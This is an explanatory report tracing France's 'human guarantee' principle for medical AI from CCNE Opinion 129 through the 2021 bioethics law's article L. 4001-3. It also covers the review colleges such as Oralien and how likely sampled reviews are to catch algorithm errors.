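# France's human guarantee for medical AI, from CCNE Opinion 129 to the 2021 bioethics law

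## What is the human guarantee, and how did it enter Opinion 129?

The human guarantee (*garantie humaine*) is a principle of French health policy under which people supervise the algorithms that clinicians use in care. They check samples of what the algorithms propose, give a second human opinion to a patient or professional who asks for one, and keep the final decision. In September 2018, France's national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, the CCNE, proposed that Parliament write the principle into law. The proposal was part of Opinion 129, the committee's contribution to the revision of the country's bioethics law. The idea came largely from David Gruson, a former hospital director, and Ethik-IA, the group he had founded to campaign for it. Parliament adopted part of the proposal in the 2021 bioethics law, chiefly as a duty to tell patients when a clinician uses a device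 based on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

### The CCNE and the 2018 consultation

The CCNE was created in 1983 and has forty members. It advises but cannot make rules. Its then president, Jean-François Delfraissy, told deputies at a 2018 hearing that it was a committee of reflection, not an agency (Assemblée nationale, *Audition du Pr Jean-François Delfraissy*, 2018).

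France covers embryo research, genetic testing, organ donation and assisted reproduction in a single bioethics law, which Parliament periodically reviews because science and social attitudes change. The laws of 1994 and 2004 called for a review every five years, but Parliament never met that deadline, and the 2011 law extended it to seven years. The CCNE recounts this history in Opinion 129, *Contribution du Comité consultatif national d’éthique à la révision de la loi* (2018). Delfraissy defended the single law by arguing that its subjects are increasingly connected and that thinking about procreation, for example, now has to take account of gene sequencing and big data.

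Since 2011 the CCNE has also had to organise a public consultation, the États généraux de la bioéthique, before each reform. Bourdaire-Mignot and Gründler (2018) explain in *La bioéthique de demain* that the CCNE must report what participants said and may add its own opinion. The 2018 consultation ran from January to June and included a website, more than 270 regional debates, more than 150 hearings and a citizens' committee. Its programme included digital health for the first time.

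On that subject, participants wanted to know how digital tools work and what happens to their data. They distrusted insurers and medical platforms. They feared that machines would impose decisions that doctor and patient should make together, and that telemedicine would become the only answer to the shortage of doctors. They insisted that humans keep the final decision, and they asked who would be responsible for a machine's errors. On health data, they offered general principles but no precise changes to the law, according to the CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), the report of a working group that Gruson helped to lead. Few people took part online. A witness at another Assemblée nationale hearing put the figures for health data at 2,730 participants and 1,188 contributions. Participants thus supported human control in general terms, but the mechanism came from specialists.

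### From Ethik-IA to the CCNE

Ethik-IA appeared in the medical press in January 2018. Gruson had left the Fédération hospitalière de France, the public hospitals' federation, in September 2017 and gathered doctors, lawyers and social scientists around him. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d’Ethik A* (2018) placed the group between total deregulation and excessive precaution that would leave AI to develop elsewhere. The group proposed the human guarantee as a way to avoid both.

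In February the group published "five keys" for regulating AI and robotics in health, which Gruson (2019), in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, later reprinted in full:

- Patients should know beforehand that an AI system will play a part in their care, and the system must not replace their consent.
- A human guarantee should apply, through regular checks of the options that the system proposes, both targeted and random, and through a second human medical opinion on request.
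- Rules on processing health data in bulk should tighten as the data become more sensitive.
- Part of the efficiency gains from AI should pay for training and for new occupations.
- An independent outside authority should oversee compliance and regularly study the effects of AI in care.

Gruson held that most of this could work under existing law and that only the duty to inform and the human guarantee needed a change in statute.

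Two other documents from early 2018 expressed similar views. In January, the national council of the Ordre des médecins, the doctors' professional body, published a report advising against trying to legislate on everything. It preferred soft law, meaning guidance and good-practice standards that courts do not enforce directly. The council also wanted industry to build tools that help with medical decisions, not systems whose decisions neither doctor nor patient could criticise or override. In March, the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani published the report of a mission on artificial intelligence that he had led for the prime minister since September 2017 (Villani, 2018). In passages that the CCNE working group quotes, he made health a priority sector for AI and warned that too many rules would protect existing arrangements for a while but lead to a loss of control over how medicine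 changes.

On 22 March 2018 Delfraissy asked Gruson and Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist and CCNE member, to lead a working group on digital technology and health. Only three of its twenty members sat on the CCNE. Four came from CERNA, a commission on research ethics in computing, and the rest included ministry officials and Jacques Lucas, vice-president of the medical council. The group held about thirty hearings of its own. Its report, which included Ethik-IA's five keys in an annex, came out on 19 November, two months after the opinion the group had helped shape.

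Opinion 129 repeats Ethik-IA's second key almost word for word, with three changes that were already in the working group's text. Ethik-IA had written that checks and second opinions *must* secure the guarantee, whereas the CCNE wrote that they *could*. The professional's final control is new, and a guarantee "of AI" became one "of digital technology in health", a far larger field.

The leading advocate of the principle also co-led the group that recommended it, so the agreement between Ethik-IA and the CCNE is not independent confirmation. However, the full committee declined at least one of the group's suggestions, that the CCNE itself become a general ethics committee covering digital technology. It proposed instead to help set up a separate body. Gruson and Kirchner both became members of the pilot committee for digital ethics that was later created (CNPEN, 2022).

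### Gruson's ranking of the risks

Gruson explained the reasoning behind the proposal to the National Assembly's fact-finding mission on the bioethics law on 23 October 2018. According to the transcript, *Audition de M. David Gruson* (Assemblée nationale, 2018), he described the ethical risks as a three-level pyramid, in descending order of importance.

Gruson thought the greatest risk was too little innovation. His main example was chronic kidney failure, for which French funding favoured dialysis three times a week in large centres, although home dialysis or a transplant was often better for the patient. Officials could expose such failures by comparing how common the disease was in each area with how many patients there got home dialysis or a transplant. Too much regulation would delay that kind of remedy.

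Another risk was that overregulation would send patients abroad. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised an algorithm that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Gruson imagined a patient who declines a referral to an ophthalmologist and instead asks for the image of the retina, to email it to the algorithm's maker in the United States. French ethical rules would not apply to that tool. Access would also depend on what patients could pay, which would undermine the solidarity on which French health insurance is based.

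Gruson reserved the third level for the dangers specific to AI. A doctor who receives a proposal drawn from hundreds of thousands of cases, with a stated certainty of 99%, may end up simply approving it. Patients may delegate their consent in the same way, as viewers do when Netflix picks their next series. They remain free to refuse but gradually lose the habit of choosing. The last danger was the neglect of atypical patients, since Gruson argued that learning systems tend to set aside outlying data, which in medicine represent people. A system tuned to the collective interest might, for instance, stop proposing a very expensive treatment to patients near the end of life. The working group described this more soberly as the old epidemiological problem of applying results from a population to an individual.

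Gruson had a fair reason to rank the risks this way in 2018, since he could already observe one harm and called the other merely potential. But the kidney example is weak support for the case against regulating clinical AI. Gruson conceded that it involved no elaborate AI, just a comparison of existing public-health data. A country that makes too few such comparisons may still need strict rules for diagnostic software.

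Gruson told the deputies that the CCNE had taken up his first point, and Opinion 129 does claim that underuse of digital technology creates unethical situations on a large scale. But the committee did not adopt the pyramid. It called the patient's loss of a say in treatment and the neglect of individual circumstances "major" issues and wrote that both needed regulation.

### What the CCNE proposed

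The CCNE adopted Opinion 129 on 18 September 2018, after eleven meetings since June, and published it a week later. Delfraissy spoke of majority assent rather than consensus, and complained that assisted reproduction and the end of life drew attention away from digital health. The chapter on digital health ends with six numbered proposals for the law (sections 6.1 to 6.6), followed by a list of "main proposals" that rewords some of them.

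Section 6.1 asks for the greatest restraint in using statutes and regulations to govern digital health. Section 6.2 then proposes the human guarantee as a fundamental principle to be set down in statute. The CCNE gave it three parts:

- regular verification, targeted and random, of the care options that decision-support algorithms propose;
- a second look by a human doctor, at the request of a patient or a health professional;
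- recognition that the professional must keep final control, in interaction with the patient, so that the decision fits the particular situation.

For the second of these, the committee included a practical mechanism, "human guarantee" telemedicine. If a patient or the treating doctor doubts an algorithm's diagnosis, another doctor would review the case remotely, under a newly recognised category of remote expert advice. Ethik-IA had worked on this with the Société française de télémédecine, the learned society for the field. Gruson also thought France could export the service, since French specialists could check algorithmic diagnoses made in other countries. He also suggested that a panel of clinicians and patient representatives periodically review a batch of cases. This panel does not appear in the opinion, although it is one way to carry out the regular checks.

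In section 6.3, the CCNE wrote that patients should be able to learn beforehand that a decision-support algorithm will be used in their care, and that its use must not weaken their free and informed consent. It suggested extra protection for vulnerable people, such as help from a *personne de confiance*, someone the patient has chosen to support them in medical decisions.

To support a medical duty to inform, the CCNE cited decision 2018-765 DC of the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews whether French statutes comply with the constitution. According to the CCNE, the Council had held that an authority must give notice beforehand when it bases an individual administrative decision on an algorithm. The CCNE was arguing by analogy, since a diagnosis is not an administrative decision, and it claimed only that a medical duty to inform seemed consistent with the ruling. It therefore wanted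 the bioethics law to state the duty explicitly.

The working group also read the same ruling to mean that an administration may not rest a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules, unless the person responsible for the processing controls and validates it. The group took this as a call for human supervision but not a ban on systems with some autonomy, and noted that hospital laboratories and imaging departments already used such systems.

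The CCNE favoured a secure national platform for health data. If Parliament chose presumed consent for uses in the public interest, as for organ donation, it would have to legislate on how to supply the platform with data. For day-to-day regulation, the committee wanted soft law within months, possibly under the general supervision of the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that assesses health products and issues good-practice guidance. This is much milder than the independent authority in Ethik-IA's fifth key.

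The CCNE thought that compensation for damage was not urgent and should be handled at European level. In its view, existing French rules on liability for things in one's care and for defective products still dealt with most cases reasonably well. The working group reached the same conclusion but described a gap that the opinion does not mention. A producer can escape liability for a defect that scientific knowledge could not have revealed when the product went on sale. If an algorithm keeps learning after its sale and then causes harm, its producer might use that defence, and the victim might receive nothing. Gruson wanted a European no-fault scheme for such cases and thought that France would handicap its own industry by acting alone. The witness who had cited the low online participation disagreed that existing rules were mostly adequate, and told the Assemblée nationale that none of the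 existing liability regimes held up under close analysis.

### Restraint and a new principle

The CCNE asked Parliament for restraint in regulating, yet in the same list it asked for a new fundamental principle. Its working group's report gives the clearest reasons for restraint. The group argued that France's main problem was using digital technology too little, and that binding rules would add to the obstacles. National law also has limited reach when patients and professionals can import tools built under weaker safeguards. The CCNE itself pointed to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had just entered French law, and wrote that a blocking approach to regulation "would not be ethical".

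European law was another reason. In December 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software that helps doctors prescribe can count as a medical device. Once such software carries the CE mark, which certifies conformity with EU rules, a member state cannot require its own prior authorisation. The working group concluded that France had lost much of its freedom to set binding national rules on the products themselves. A rule about how clinicians use an algorithm was more promising than another test of the algorithm.

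The two requests are compatible if Parliament states the principle in general terms and leaves its content to professional guidance. Gruson explicitly defended this division, arguing that a broad norm would let hospitals and clinicians devise their own methods. The drawback is that section 6.2 does not specify who must carry out the checks, how often, or what happens after a bad result. Unless the HAS or the profession filled in those details, the principle would impose no specific obligation on anyone.

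Several people close to the debate had doubts about so much flexibility. In June 2018, Lucas argued in *Ethique du numérique en santé* that ethical principles would have no real effect unless statutes and the regulations that apply them gave those principles the force of law. Lucas was an officer of the medical council, which had praised soft law five months earlier but had never ruled out legislation. The legal scholars Bourdaire-Mignot and Gründler also questioned the risks of a very flexible law, given what was at stake.

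They also report that, elsewhere in Opinion 129, the CCNE held that a law should be as clear and precise as possible when it creates prohibitions or new rights, and more general when it only rebalances existing values. This is hard to reconcile with section 6.2. A patient's entitlement to a second human opinion on an algorithm's proposal looks much more like a new right, so by the committee's own test, that part of the guarantee called for precise drafting.

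### Every use, or a sample?

The list of main proposals defines the human guarantee as human supervision of every use of digital technology in health, with an obligation to offer anyone who wishes it, at any time, contact with a human who can pass on all the information about their care. Section 6.2 instead provides for checks on some of the proposals that algorithms make, and for a medical opinion when someone asks. The two texts therefore differ both in scope and in the right they would give, since a person who can pass on this information is not necessarily a doctor who will re-examine a diagnosis.

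The summary version is unworkable if taken literally, because the CCNE defined "digital" to include the storage, processing and transmission of information, whether or not AI is involved. Supervision of every use would cover even appointment systems and emailed test results. The wording is probably this broad because the label changed from a guarantee of AI to a guarantee of digital technology, since the procedures themselves still concern decision-support algorithms. Yet readers met the summary first. Two days after publication, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) listed supervision of every digital use in care as the first of the committee's safeguards. Its headline said that the CCNE mistrusts AI, although the committee's first proposal was to make the spread of digital technology a priority.

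Section 6.2 is the better guide to what the CCNE intended, and the three safeguards it describes protect patients in different ways. Random checks can show that an algorithm has begun to make errors across many cases, but not in time to help a patient whose file isn't selected. A second opinion helps only if the patient or the doctor already has a doubt. In an ordinary consultation, where nobody has a doubt and the file isn't being checked, the professional's final control is the only safeguard.

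That control is also the part most vulnerable to the danger Gruson described, that a doctor will just press the button. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong automation bias. The CCNE saw at least some of this difficulty. It noted a consensus in France that the final decision should belong to the doctor, then asked whether doctors had the training to understand how a digital system reaches its proposal and to weigh that proposal in their own decision. A few pages later, it concluded that medical training was very badly matched to the spread of digital technology.

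## What does the 2021 law require when a clinician uses AI?

Parliament finished revising the bioethics law in the summer of 2021, nearly three years after Opinion 129. Article 17 of the new law added one article on AI, L. 4001-3, to the Public Health Code. It requires clinicians who use certain machine-learning devices to make sure their patients know, gives other professionals access to the results, and requires designers to make their algorithms explainable. It does not use the words *garantie humaine* or require a clinician to check the algorithm's output or take the final decision.

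### The four clauses

Clause I of the *LOI no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* (2021) applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device for prevention, diagnosis or care, and the device includes an algorithm that learned from "massive data". The law does not define "massive data". A product's legal status as a medical device depends on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Scheduling and billing software is therefore outside the clause. An app that patients use on their own is also outside it, because no professional has decided to use it.

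The professional must ensure that the patient has been informed of the device's use and, where relevant, of the resulting interpretation. Someone else, such as a colleague or a receptionist, can inform the patient, and the clause does not require a written notice or a signature. Nobody has to explain to the patient how the algorithm works, although the government's first draft would have required it.

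The clause is hard to apply when no clinician deliberately chooses to use AI. A hospital may buy a scanner with built-in software that applies machine learning to every image, and the radiologist may not know it is there. The hospital arguably made the decision, but the duty falls on health professionals. Le Quotidien du Médecin pointed out in June 2021 that doctors would first have to work out which products contain algorithms and understand how they work.

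Clause II requires that the other professionals involved, such as the GP who referred the patient, be told that a colleague used the algorithm. They must also have access to the patient data it used and to its results. The clause does not specify who must tell them or how long the data must be kept.

Under clause III, designers must ensure that users, presumably clinicians, can understand how the algorithm functions. A designer could plausibly comply with general documentation on the model's training data, its inputs and where it performs badly. On a stricter reading, designers would also have to enable a radiologist to understand why the software flagged a particular shadow, which would be much harder with large neural networks. The first reading is more natural because the clause refers to the algorithm's functioning, not to individual results.

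Clause IV requires the minister for health to issue an order setting out the nature of the devices concerned and how professionals may use them. The minister must first consult the HAS and the CNIL, France's data-protection authority. The law set no deadline for the order, and it is unclear whether any minister has issued it.

If there is no order, clinicians probably still have to inform their patients. Under the Civil Code, a statute normally takes effect the day after publication, except for provisions that need implementing measures to operate. Clause I is precise enough to apply without an order in an obvious case. But a clinician accused of a breach could reply that Parliament left the nature of the devices to the minister, and that in a doubtful case nobody can tell whether a product is covered. The phrase "how professionals may use them" is also broad enough that a minister could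 arguably use an order to require some of the checks that Parliament left out.

### From the 2019 bill to the final text

Article 11 of the Ministère des solidarités et de la santé's *Projet de loi relatif à la bioéthique*, the government's 2019 bill, covered algorithms. The professional who communicated the results would have to tell the patient that an algorithm had been used and how it worked. A health professional would have to take part in any adaptation of the algorithm's parameters for a particular patient, and could change that adaptation. The bill also required traceability, a record of what the algorithm had done and which data it had used, available to the professionals concerned.

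The clause on parameters was the bill's only provision for human control. It covered the algorithm's settings but not its output, so a doctor could have complied with the clause and still accepted the result without questioning it.

In September 2019 the deputy Philippe Berta, a rapporteur for the bill (a member who steers a text through the chamber), tightened this clause with *Amendement no 2322* (Berta, 2019). Under the earlier wording, adaptation happened "with" a professional's intervention. The amendment barred adaptation without one and removed the professional's express power to change the adaptation. The committee text of the Assemblée nationale contains both changes.

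The Senate, the upper house, preferred the principle that no medical decision could rest on an algorithm and added it at first reading, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi bioéthique* (2021), a summary of the successive readings. Later documents show that the rule concerned decisions based *solely* on an algorithm. The Senate also wanted patients to receive the information beforehand.

Berta rewrote the article in June 2020 through *Amendement no 1469* (Berta, 2020). He accepted prior information and kept traceability, so that the algorithm would not work as a "black box". He also introduced the ministerial order, which at that stage was to list the types of algorithm concerned and set how long to keep the records. One of his stated aims was for a professional to validate the results, but the amendment did not expressly require it. The text that deputies then sent to the Sénat omitted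 both the clause on parameters and the rule on decisions.

The phrase "garantie humaine" entered the bill in early 2021. The Senate's committee restored the rule on decisions in January, and the full chamber then specified that a principle of human guarantee applied to algorithms used in a medical act. Senators deleted the traceability requirement in the same reading. A joint committee of the two houses met on 4 February but failed to agree on the bill.

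The phrase lasted only a few months. In May, *Amendement no 1042* (Berta, 2021) proposed a new version of the article. Its first listed aim was to delete the rule against decisions based solely on an algorithm, and Berta gave no reason for this. The new version did not mention the human guarantee either. It covered only medical devices and replaced traceability with professionals' access to the patient's data and the results, which is less than a record of what the algorithm did. Berta's explanatory note still justified the ministerial order partly by the "traceability" obligations attached to these devices, although his text no longer contained them.

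In June, at the government's request, the deputies removed the words *au préalable* (beforehand), and they added the clause on explainability. The text they sent to the Senate became law with only the numbering of its clauses changed. The Senate's committee called the loss of prior information highly regrettable but did not try to restore it. By then the two houses disagreed so much about the bill as a whole, above all about assisted reproduction, that the committee proposed rejecting it without examining the articles.

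Article 11 drew little attention. Le Quotidien du Médecin counted about ten amendments to it among the 1,844 tabled for the Assembly's last full reading. The CCNE had proposed sample checks and a second medical opinion, but the government left both out of its original bill and none of the Assembly's versions added them, so their omission did not result from the dispute between the two houses.

### Informing patients beforehand

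In *Amendement no 418*, Isaac-Sibille (2021) argued against requiring clinicians to inform patients beforehand, because radiologists, ophthalmologists and laboratory doctors often meet the patient only after the examination and its analysis. A technician takes the blood sample or the image, and the specialist decides during the analysis whether AI would help. The specialist can then tell the patient at the follow-up appointment. Isaac-Sibille argued that informing everyone beforehand would require an extra appointment before every examination, when these specialists don't yet know whether they will use AI, and would defeat the aim of avoiding redundant medical acts.

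The amendment fell without a separate vote when deputies adopted Berta's rewrite, which kept "beforehand". Isaac-Sibille's position prevailed a few days later through the government's amendment. That position was close to the government's 2019 proposal, which required the information to be given at the time of the results.

The best reason for keeping the word is that a patient who learns of the software afterwards can no longer refuse it or ask for a reading without it. Being told at the follow-up appointment may help the patient question the result, but not change how the doctor reached it. Opinion 129 had asked for prior information, and Berta had twice listed it among the aims of his amendments.

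The practical objection was also weaker than it looked, because Berta's wording already let professionals "make sure" that the patient had the information without giving it in person. A sentence in the appointment letter saying that the department may use AI to help read images would probably have been enough. Patients could easily have ignored it, and they could not have learned from it whether the radiologist would actually use the software, but anyone with an objection would have had the chance to raise it.

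Emergencies are a better argument for the government's change. A strict duty to inform patients beforehand would have needed an exception for someone who arrives unconscious after a stroke, and Clause I has none. But Parliament could have added that exception and still required clinicians to inform all other patients beforehand.

Deputies deliberately removed the word specifying that the patient must be informed before the professional uses the device, and a court would be unlikely to read that requirement back into the law. A lawyer could still argue for it, because the final text refers to a patient who "has been informed".

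### The law and Opinion 129 compared

| Safeguard | Opinion 129 (2018) | Article L. 4001-3 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the algorithm | Regular, both targeted and random | None |
| Second opinion | From a human doctor, on request | None |
| Final human decision | The professional keeps final control | No rule; the Assembly deleted the Senate's version |
| Prior information | Patients should be able to learn beforehand | Duty to inform, at no fixed time |
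| Consent | Use of an algorithm must not weaken it | Not mentioned; general law applies |

Gruson and some lawyers nevertheless hold that article 17 brought the human guarantee into French law. Le Quotidien du Médecin took the same view in June 2021, when it wrote that article 11 introduced the notion. The newspaper quoted a version of the duty to inform that was already out of date, since it still included the word "beforehand".

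This view has some merit. Clause I implies that a health professional, not a machine, decides whether to use the device. Clinicians need access to the data and an explanation of the algorithm to supervise the device, and Berta said in 2020 that he wanted professionals to validate the results. A reader with Opinion 129 in mind can see a common purpose in the article.

The parliamentary history weighs heavily against a court finding the human guarantee in article L. 4001-3. The Senate put the principle into the bill by name, but the Assembly replaced that version with one that left it out. The Assembly also removed the one sentence that would have stopped a doctor from relying on an algorithm alone. A professional can comply with the article as written and still approve whatever the software proposes.

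The article therefore mainly imposes a duty to inform, with two supporting duties towards clinicians. It makes human supervision easier but does not require it. The Senate's bare principle might by itself have imposed as little as section 6.2 of Opinion 129, but it would have given courts something to interpret.

Outside the 2021 law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives some protection to the final human decision. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *Amendement no 545*, Chiche, Bagarry and colleagues (2021) relied on this article and the corresponding article of the French data-protection act to argue that a medical decision must not rest exclusively on an algorithm. But the regulation allows exceptions, and the restriction may not apply if a doctor looks even briefly at a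 result before approving it.

### A radiologist, a fixed rule and a chatbot

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan with software that marks possible tumours. The software learned from a very large set of images, and its maker sells it as a medical device, so L. 4001-3 clearly applies. The radiologist must make sure that the patient knows about the software, which can happen when they discuss the results. If the software marks a nodule and this contributes to the diagnosis, the patient should hear about that too. The GP who ordered the scan must be told that the radiologist used the software and must be able to see the images and the marks. The maker must have ensured that how the software works can be explained to the radiologist.

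Article L. 4001-3 requires nothing more in this case. The radiologist does not have to look at the scan before seeing the software's marks, or record any disagreement with them. The hospital does not have to review a sample of past scans, and the patient has no special right to a second reading by a human. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, there may still have been no breach of the article.

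The article does not cover a tool that only applies rules written by specialists, such as one that recommends a follow-up scan whenever a nodule exceeds a certain size, because the tool never learned from data. This is true even though such a tool may also be a medical device, and a wrong threshold could harm many patients. The government's 2019 wording, "algorithmic processing of massive data", might have covered the tool if it processed enough data. In amendment 1469, Berta instead made the test depend on the data from which the algorithm had learned. A tool that uses machine learning to outline the nodule and then applies a fixed threshold is still covered, because it includes a learned algorithm.

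The law excludes general chatbots for a different reason. If the radiologist describes the scan to one and asks for possible diagnoses, the radiologist is using a system trained on massive data for diagnosis. But the chatbot is not a medical device if its maker does not intend it for medical purposes. The Assembly's 2020 text would have covered this use, since it applied to any algorithm that had learned from massive data and that a professional used in care. Berta's narrower wording of May 2021 excluded it, about eighteen months before ChatGPT was released.

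Perversely, article L. 4001-3 requires a radiologist to tell the patient about software that has gone through the conformity procedure for medical devices, but not about a chatbot that has not. Professional secrecy, data-protection law and liability for careless diagnosis still apply when the radiologist uses the chatbot. If a company sells a chatbot specifically to help with diagnosis, the chatbot becomes a medical device and L. 4001-3 applies.

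### Older patient rights and the cost of a breach

French patients had strong rights to information and consent well before 2021. The act of 4 March 2002 on patients' rights, now part of the Public Health Code, requires professionals to explain the usefulness, consequences, and common or serious risks of the examinations and treatments they propose, as well as the alternatives. This duty has an exception for emergencies. In a dispute, the professional must prove that they gave the information. Another article of the code forbids any medical act or treatment without free and informed consent, which the patient can withdraw at any time. Patients can also see their medical records.

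None of this refers to the tools that a doctor uses to interpret an examination. A patient consents to the scan, but the 2002 act probably did not oblige a radiologist to mention software that helped to read it. L. 4001-3 requires the patient to be told about the devices it covers, which is its clearest addition to patients' rights. It does not give the patient a separate choice about their use. An amendment by Chiche and colleagues, which fell in May 2021, would have required the patient's express consent before the professional used an algorithm and again at every stage. They presented it as a way to uphold the principles of the 2002 act, although it went further than the act.

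Article L. 4001-3 sets no penalty for a breach, although the same law punishes storing embryos without authorisation with two years in prison and a fine of €30,000. A clinician who fails to mention an algorithm therefore faces only professional discipline and ordinary liability.

The Ordre des médecins can discipline doctors who neglect their duty to inform, and patients can sue, but neither is a strong threat. In court, patients who were not properly informed usually obtain compensation because a risk materialised and they lost a chance to refuse the treatment or prepare for the outcome. A patient who discovers months later that software helped to read a scan correctly would struggle to show such a loss. If the software and the radiologist both missed a tumour, the patient's main complaint would be the missed diagnosis, and the failure to mention the software would add little to the claim.

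## How is the human guarantee applied, and does it catch errors?

Neither Opinion 129 nor the 2021 law sets out how a hospital should check an algorithm's work. The best-developed method in France is the review panel that Gruson suggested, known as a human guarantee college. By 2023 Ethik-IA had counted about a dozen supervision schemes, but there seem to be no published figures for the errors they found. Any estimate of what a college can catch therefore has to be based on its design and on experiments on how doctors behave when an algorithm's output is wrong.

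### The college that Gruson proposed

Gruson described the college to deputies in October 2018, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018), and added some details in an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin. It would work as follows:

1. A hospital, or the health services of a local area, brings together doctors, other care staff and patient representatives.
2. Every two or three months, the college takes 20 or 30 files in which an algorithm gave a diagnosis. It picks them at random or because something went wrong.
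3. A human gives a second opinion on each file.
4. The members judge whether the algorithm still diagnoses well. They also look for the ethical risks that Gruson had listed, such as doctors who approve whatever the software proposes.
5. If the algorithm has drifted, the college takes the problem to the maker, who corrects it.

Gruson modelled this on the meetings at which French specialists from several disciplines discuss a patient's treatment. He also compared it to buying an MRI scanner. The manufacturer is responsible for the technical inspection, which can extend to the computer code. The college does quality control and looks only at the medical results, so its members don't need to understand the code.

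### Oralien, the first college

The first college began in dentistry. The Union française pour la santé bucco-dentaire (UFSBD), which promotes dental health, runs a programme called Oralien in homes for older and disabled people. Staff photograph a resident's mouth with a smartphone, normally every six months. Software from the French company DentalMonitoring checks the photographs for more than 130 kinds of finding, combines the results with questionnaire answers and produces recommendations for the staff and the resident's dentist.

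Gruson explained the review at a symposium in October 2022, whose proceedings appeared as UFSBD's *Prévention bucco-dentaire et handicap, la e-santé un véritable atout !* (2023). The organisers drew files at random from those the software had already processed and removed traces of the AI's involvement. Dentists working for the UFSBD then examined the files to see what a human dentist would have concluded, and recorded any differences on a standard form.

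Removing the traces of the software's answer is the best feature of this design, because reviewers who can see that answer may be inclined to agree with it, just like the clinicians whose work they are checking.

By October 2022 the dentists had completed five rounds of reviews. Gruson called the results very reassuring and said that DentalMonitoring had made corrections on some side issues. The reviews had also shown where staff needed more training. He did not tell the symposium how many files the dentists had read or how often they had disagreed with the software. *IA et Santé* (Heard and Gruson, 2024), a paper for the think tank Terra Nova, reports that Oralien covered 48 nursing homes and that the organisers had cut the reviews from four a year to two because of the results. Without the figures on files read and disagreements, outsiders cannot judge whether the cut was justified.

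The official evaluation was not designed to fill this gap. It was to include about 2,750 nursing-home residents in the first year and 3,550 in the third, enough for a serious test of the software. But the Ministère de la Santé's *Résumé du protocole d’évaluation de l’expérimentation Article 51 UFSBD* provides for no control group, and its questions cover organisation, oral hygiene, cost and whether the programme could expand, not the software's accuracy or the college.

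At the symposium, the director of an association that runs homes for disabled people reported that oral hygiene and care had improved for about 30 of 34 residents in one home and 22 of 25 in another. This is encouraging for the programme, but training staff and reminding them to look after residents' teeth could have produced the same improvement even if the software was mediocre.

### Other schemes and the label

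Outside dentistry, less is known about what the reviewers do. Heard and Gruson list pilot schemes in radiology (under DRIM France IA, an association of the profession's four main bodies), in laboratory medicine, and in the cancer centres of the Unicancer network. Gruson also mentioned pathology and pharmacy to Le Quotidien du Médecin in 2023, and the Saint-Joseph hospital was planning a college for its emergency, pharmacy and radiology departments. These schemes are at very different stages. DRIM France IA, for example, is described as treating the monitoring of AI tools for drift as a major concern, not as running a college that has produced results. Heard and Gruson found that human control practices varied widely.

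In February 2023 Ethik-IA and the Paris public hospitals launched a label for AI systems that comply with the human guarantee (*Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA*, Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2023). Ethik-IA runs it with the hospitals' Digital Medical Hub. Dalvia, a generative AI tool from La Poste Santé & Autonomie that summarises patients' records, was developed within the labelling process. Its designers built in human supervision and compliance with the EU's AI Act from the start. Dalvia has a different weakness from a tool that reads X-rays, because a summary can leave out an allergy even if every sentence in it is true, and a reviewer would have to read the whole record to notice.

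Ethik-IA also led the drafting of Spec 2213, a guide to the colleges published in 2024 by Afnor, the French standards body. Both the guide and the label provide for patient representatives. One representative, Gérard Perrier, described the experience in *L’intelligence artificielle au chevet des malades* (2024), a manifesto by France Assos Santé, the national federation of patient associations. He said the colleges accepted representatives well but could easily forget them. He wanted representatives to have more than a symbolic place and admitted that they would have to learn more about AI to earn it.

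Gruson has a professional interest in the human guarantee, which matters when weighing his accounts of it. He signed *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé* in August 2022 as director of the health programme at Luminess and co-founder of Ethik-IA. Luminess digitises hospital records and helps hospitals develop AI, and the article describes those services, including support with ethical regulation. Ethik-IA promoted the principle, helped design the colleges, led the work on the guide and co-runs the label. It therefore knows the subject well but is poorly placed to judge whether the method works. Gruson has also called the college a recommendation of the CCNE, although Opinion 129 does not mention one.

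Public bodies now give hospitals and companies reasons to take part. Since 2020 the HAS has included the human guarantee in its questions about AI devices submitted for health insurance reimbursement. Two criteria on AI entered hospital certification in September 2025. If hospitals set up colleges to satisfy an inspector, publishing the colleges' findings will matter even more.

### What 30 cases can reveal

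Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewers recognise every error they see. If the college reviews 30 random cases, it has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98^30) of seeing at least one error. At an error rate of 5%, the chance rises to about 79%. The table extends the calculation to a full year of meetings.

| Random cases reviewed | Chance of seeing an error at a 2% rate | At a 5% rate |
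|---|---|---|
| 20 (one small session) | 33% | 64% |
| 30 (one session) | 45% | 79% |
| 60 (two sessions of 30) | 70% | 95% |
| 120 (four sessions) | 91% | 99.8% |
| 180 (six sessions) | 97% | More than 99.9% |

So a college that meets six times a year will almost certainly come across an error. A single session is much less informative. Even 30 correct cases in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. If Oralien's dentists read 30 files in each round, going from four rounds a year to two cut their yearly chance of seeing an error from 91% to 70%, assuming a 2% error rate.

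Noticing that an algorithm has got worse is harder still. A college might raise the alarm whenever it finds two or more errors in 30 files. If a software update doubled the algorithm's error rate from 2% to 4%, the college would raise the alarm in about 34% of sessions after the update, but also in 12% of sessions before it. Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only 70% of them, the chance of finding one in a session at the 2% rate falls from 45% to about 34%.

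Opinion 129 asked for targeted checks as well as random ones. At a meeting in Corsica in September 2024, patient representatives discussed software that helps emergency doctors at the Ajaccio hospital read X-rays. They had heard that such tools are worse at detecting spinal fractures than other fractures, and that some patients elsewhere had complained of long delays after a spinal fracture was missed. France Assos Santé gives no evidence that software caused those delays, but the concern illustrates the kind of error that targeted checks could help find, one concentrated in a single group of patients.

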